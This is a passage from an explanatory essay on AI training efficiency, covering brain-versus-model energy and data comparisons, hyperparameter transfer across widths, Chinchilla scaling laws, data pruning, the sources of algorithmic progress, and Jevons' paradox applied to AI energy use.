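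Poggio hopes for a theory of AI based on principles like those of molecular biology, and does not expect it to take the form of four equations. The double helix explains how cells copy genetic information, but it can't be used to predict everything about an organism. He also allows that AI systems may develop the theory themselves, and that people may not be able to understand it.

### The brain and the training run

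People who expect large savings in AI usually point to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts (Wang, 2026, *How does the brain do more with less energy?*). At that rate, a brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years. In *Grok 4 training resources*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours and cost $490 million. About 98,000 brains would use that much energy in 18 years. Poleg, in *Frontier training power draw*, puts the largest training run as of August 2026 at over 100 megawatts, which would power five million brains.

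The gap in data is at least as wide. Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model trained on 20 trillion to 200 trillion tokens therefore receives 100,000 to a million tokens for every word a person hears or reads by adulthood.

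These ratios overstate the waste. A trained model can be copied any number of times, whereas every child has to learn from scratch, and no person knows as many languages and subjects as a large model. The ratios also compare training a model with living as a person, and the model does much better when the comparison is with its use. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a free chatbot needs about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. A brain uses that much in 108 seconds, so a person who spends five minutes on a reply uses more energy than the chatbot. Programs that work through long tasks need far more energy than a chatbot.

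Evolution makes it harder to compare how much data people and models need. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay of June 2026, argues that people start with a great deal of knowledge, some inherited and some from childhood. It cites an experiment in which the time people needed to finish a simple video game rose from under 2 minutes to over 20 when researchers disguised objects such as ladders and keys so that players could no longer recognise them. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, too little to store anything like the weights of a large model. Evolution may have supplied a good way of learning, which is what engineers would like to find.

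In a comment on the essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a fairer test: give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience, then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Nobody can do this. The essay's author saw a 60% chance that about two years of real driving would be enough for a much larger version of an existing method to learn to drive as well as a person.

There is some direct evidence that models can learn from less data. Entrants to the BabyLM competition train language models on a fixed limit of 100 million words, comparable to what a child hears, and the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. The tests mainly measured grammar and language understanding, so this does not show that so little text could produce a model that knows law or medicine.

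### Copying settings from small networks to large ones

Before training a network, engineers choose settings such as the step size η. A bad choice can waste the whole run, and testing ten choices at full size takes ten runs. Trials on a small network take little computation, but the best step size for a small network is often wrong for a large one. Yang and colleagues, in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widened a simple image network from 256 units per layer to 8,192 and found that the best step size changed by roughly a factor of ten.

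A network with a single middle layer of n units shows why. Its input x passes through weights u₁ to uₙ and then through weights v₁ to vₙ, so the output is x times the sum

v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ.

By the usual convention each u starts at a random value around 1 in size and each v at around 1/√n, which keeps the sum near 1 in size whatever the width. One training step adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ depends on the step size and the error. The sum then gains the term

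θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) ≈ θn.

The sum moves by about 100θ with 100 units and by about 10,000θ with 10,000 units, so a step that suits the narrow network makes the wide network's output explode.

The remedy is to start each v at around 1/n, divide its steps by n, and multiply the steps of each u by n. The term above becomes about θ. The term from the steps of the u weights, nθ(v₁² + … + vₙ²), is also about θ, because each v² is around 1/n². The sum now moves by about 2θ at any width. Yang and colleagues worked out similar rules for every layer of a realistic network, so that engineers can find good settings on a narrow network and copy them to a wide one.

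Researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the training. BERT-large, which has 350 million weights, also beat its published results when trained with settings copied from a model with 13 million.

The theory predicted how each setting should change with width, but not its best value, which engineers still find by trial on the small network. Yang and colleagues also found that settings carry over when the depth of the network or the length of training changes, but they had only experiments to support this. Settings that stop a network from memorising its examples do not carry over.

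Other researchers have since extended the rules to changes in depth. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and does not fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. Studies in 2024 and 2025 suggested that a few statistics of the network stabilize quickly as it widens and largely determine the best settings.

### How large a network, and how much data

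A company with a fixed computing budget must decide how to split it between a larger network and more training data. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND calculations, so doubling one means halving the other. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls smoothly as the network, data and computing grow. They concluded that a developer with ten times the budget should make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times the data. Companies followed this advice and trained ever larger networks on about 300 billion tokens.

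Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer: with ten times the budget, both should grow about 3.2 times. One of their methods fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The next term is the error added by the network's limited size, and the last is the error added by limited data. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

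They then tested the result by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier and much larger model also from DeepMind. The table applies the formula to both models.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Error from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
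| Total predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's shortage of data hurt its performance almost five times as much as its limited size did. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. On a broad test of knowledge, it scored 67.5%, over seven points higher than Gopher. Because it is a quarter of the size, it also needs only about a quarter of the calculations to produce each word.

Very little of this came from theory. Hoffmann and colleagues took the general shape of the formula from a standard way of dividing up error, but they got every constant from measurements. When other researchers refitted the same data in 2024, the exponent for data changed from 0.28 to about 0.37. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory can reliably predict these exponents for realistic networks. The correction came from better experiments. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for reducing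 the step size in all its runs, whatever their length. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and so made extra data look less useful relative to model size. Most of the group's models were also much smaller than the ones companies applied the rule to, so this too was extrapolation.

But the fitted law does count as understanding in the sense used here, because it predicted that a model nobody had trained would beat one four times its size. It also helps to explain the gap between models and people. Larger networks learn more from each token, so one might hope to match a child simply by enlarging the network. Patel used the formula to check. In a network with the best balance of size and data, the two error terms stand in the ratio β to α. Making the network infinitely large removes the size term, and the data can then shrink until its own term has grown to fill the space.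 The saving is

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5,

or about 7 with the constants from 2024. A saving of that size hardly touches a gap of 100,000. The calculation extends the formula far beyond the networks it was fitted to, but it does suggest that people learn in some different way.

Developers no longer follow Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 training tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio gives the lowest error only for a fixed amount of training computation, and that a popular model also takes computation to run. Producing a token takes about two calculations per weight, so a model of Chinchilla's size that produced 10 trillion tokens would need 1.4 × 10²⁴ calculations, more than twice as many as its training took. Developers therefore train smaller models on many more tokens per weight than Chinchilla's ratio, which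 takes more computation at first and less afterwards.

### Choosing the examples

Extra data brings diminishing returns because most new examples repeat what the network has already learned. Suppose a program has to find the point between 0 and 1 where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With 1,000 random examples, it can locate that point to within about a thousandth. If it can test the middle of the remaining range each time instead, it needs only ten examples for the same precision.

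Sorscher and colleagues, in *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), studied how much a network could gain if engineers discarded the less useful examples before training. Under an ordinary power law, error might fall as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so each halving requires four times as much data, and reducing error from 8% to 1% takes 64 times as much. The theory, worked out for a very simple learner, predicted that with a good enough ranking of the examples, error could fall exponentially, so that each halving would need the same number of additional examples. It also predicted that engineers should keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce.

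Experiments with image networks on three standard datasets did show error falling faster than a power law. But the theory assumes a good ranking of the examples and does not provide one, so Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of ranking the examples in ImageNet. They also developed a new one that took little compute and did about as well as the best methods that use human labels.

The exponential gain has been hard to reach. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example separately cannot beat the power law when engineers keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the largest savings were expected. Its experiments show performance dropping sharply in that range. Developers of language models now filter their data heavily, but they mostly choose filters by training models on the filtered data and comparing how well they perform.

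### The case for a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues think such partial results belong to a general theory of how networks learn, which they call "learning mechanics". They offer five lines of evidence for it. Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly, and these learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Very wide networks behave more simply than narrow ones, as gases do when they have huge numbers of molecules. A few overall quantities, such as error, follow simple laws. Researchers can separate the effects of individual settings, as Yang's group did. Finally, networks of different designs, trained on different data, often learn to represent the world in similar ways.

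One of the simple laws is that, in many networks, the curvature of the loss around the current weights rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there without training failing. In a simple valley with curvature h, 2/η is the boundary between settling and diverging, because each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1, the boundary is at h = 20. When h is 19, the factor is −0.9, so the weights swing from side to side but settle. When h is 21, the factor is −1.1, and every swing is larger than the last. Researchers can now explain fairly well why the curvature stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

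Simon and colleagues admit that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Some sceptics object that capable people have looked for a theory for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that most of the behaviour worth explaining appeared only recently, that more researchers from other sciences have joined the search, and that major sciences usually took decades too. They answer sceptics who consider large language models too complicated by arguing that a theory of one part can be useful on its own, as the transfer of settings shows.

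Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that AI is more likely to make the discoveries with human experts than alone, and that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can follow. The prediction about human experts may not hold for long, but the argument from oversight does not depend on it. A theory that only machines understood might save a lot of electricity and still leave engineers unable to judge whether a system is safe.

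### Where the gains came from

If theory were the main source of efficiency, recent progress ought to show it. By one widely used estimate, better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible by removing improvements from a small modern network. Together, the improvements tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have given 21.7.

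Much of the rest seems to come from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The largest was the move from an older design, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, to the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once. In small experiments the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing to reach one level of error and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the budgets of 2023 and obtained this breakdown:

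352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360.

An effect that hardly matters in small examples dominates in large ones, as in the bridges Sibly and Walker studied, but here it helps the builder. The figure of 352 is uncertain because it extrapolates from experiments with the older design to budgets more than 100,000 times larger. If it is roughly right, the largest saving came from an invention that its designers at Google justified by experiment in 2017, and the second largest, which was much smaller, came from a fitted law.

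Other researchers give most of the credit to data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, in many combinations. Newer data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their figures for yearly progress imply that the two together cut it by a factor of only about 15, much less than the product of the two factors, 44.

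Patel and Han warn that large models may depend less on careful filtering, and that many improvements in method were valuable because they made large training runs possible. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, thinks that better data and effects of scale both matter, but that neither explanation fully fits the numbers. It also describes the savings from training a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the computing, but the larger model had to be trained first.

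These studies tune each network before comparing it with the others, so they do not count the trial runs that a good rule for choosing settings makes unnecessary. Those runs use a lot of computing. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of the computing that three AI companies spent on research and development. If experiments take 80% of a company's computing and the final run takes the other 20%, a rule that halves the computing for experiments saves 40% of the total, while halving the computing for the final run saves 10%.

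The computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument that scale beats insight. In chess, Go and speech recognition, researchers had tried to build their own knowledge into programs, and simpler methods that used more computing eventually overtook those programs. This is good evidence against programming a network with theories of grammar, but weaker evidence against studying how networks learn, because a company that relies on scale still has to decide how to divide its budget, and the industry divided it badly for two years.

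Patel makes a more practical case for tolerating waste. A person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a model that learns this way can be, because its owner spreads the cost over billions of sessions. Grok 4's $490 million training cost comes to 49 cents per session over a billion sessions.

### What happens to the savings

More efficient training has not reduced the energy that AI uses. AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but Epoch AI also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, because developers use the savings to build larger models, which then attract more customers.

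In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons described the same effect in Scottish ironmaking. Ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, but their total coal consumption then rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because cheaper iron found more buyers. The claim that understanding saves energy therefore applies to the energy needed for a given result, such as a ton of iron or a model of a given ability, and not to total consumption. Perronet's thinner piers likewise saved stone in each pier but did not make his bridges cheap.

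A driverless car is a partial exception, because its computer has fixed power and memory and must respond within a fraction of a second. Engineers who find a way to make a network a quarter of the size drive equally well can run it on a cheaper computer, or use the spare capacity for a better network or an independent safety monitor.
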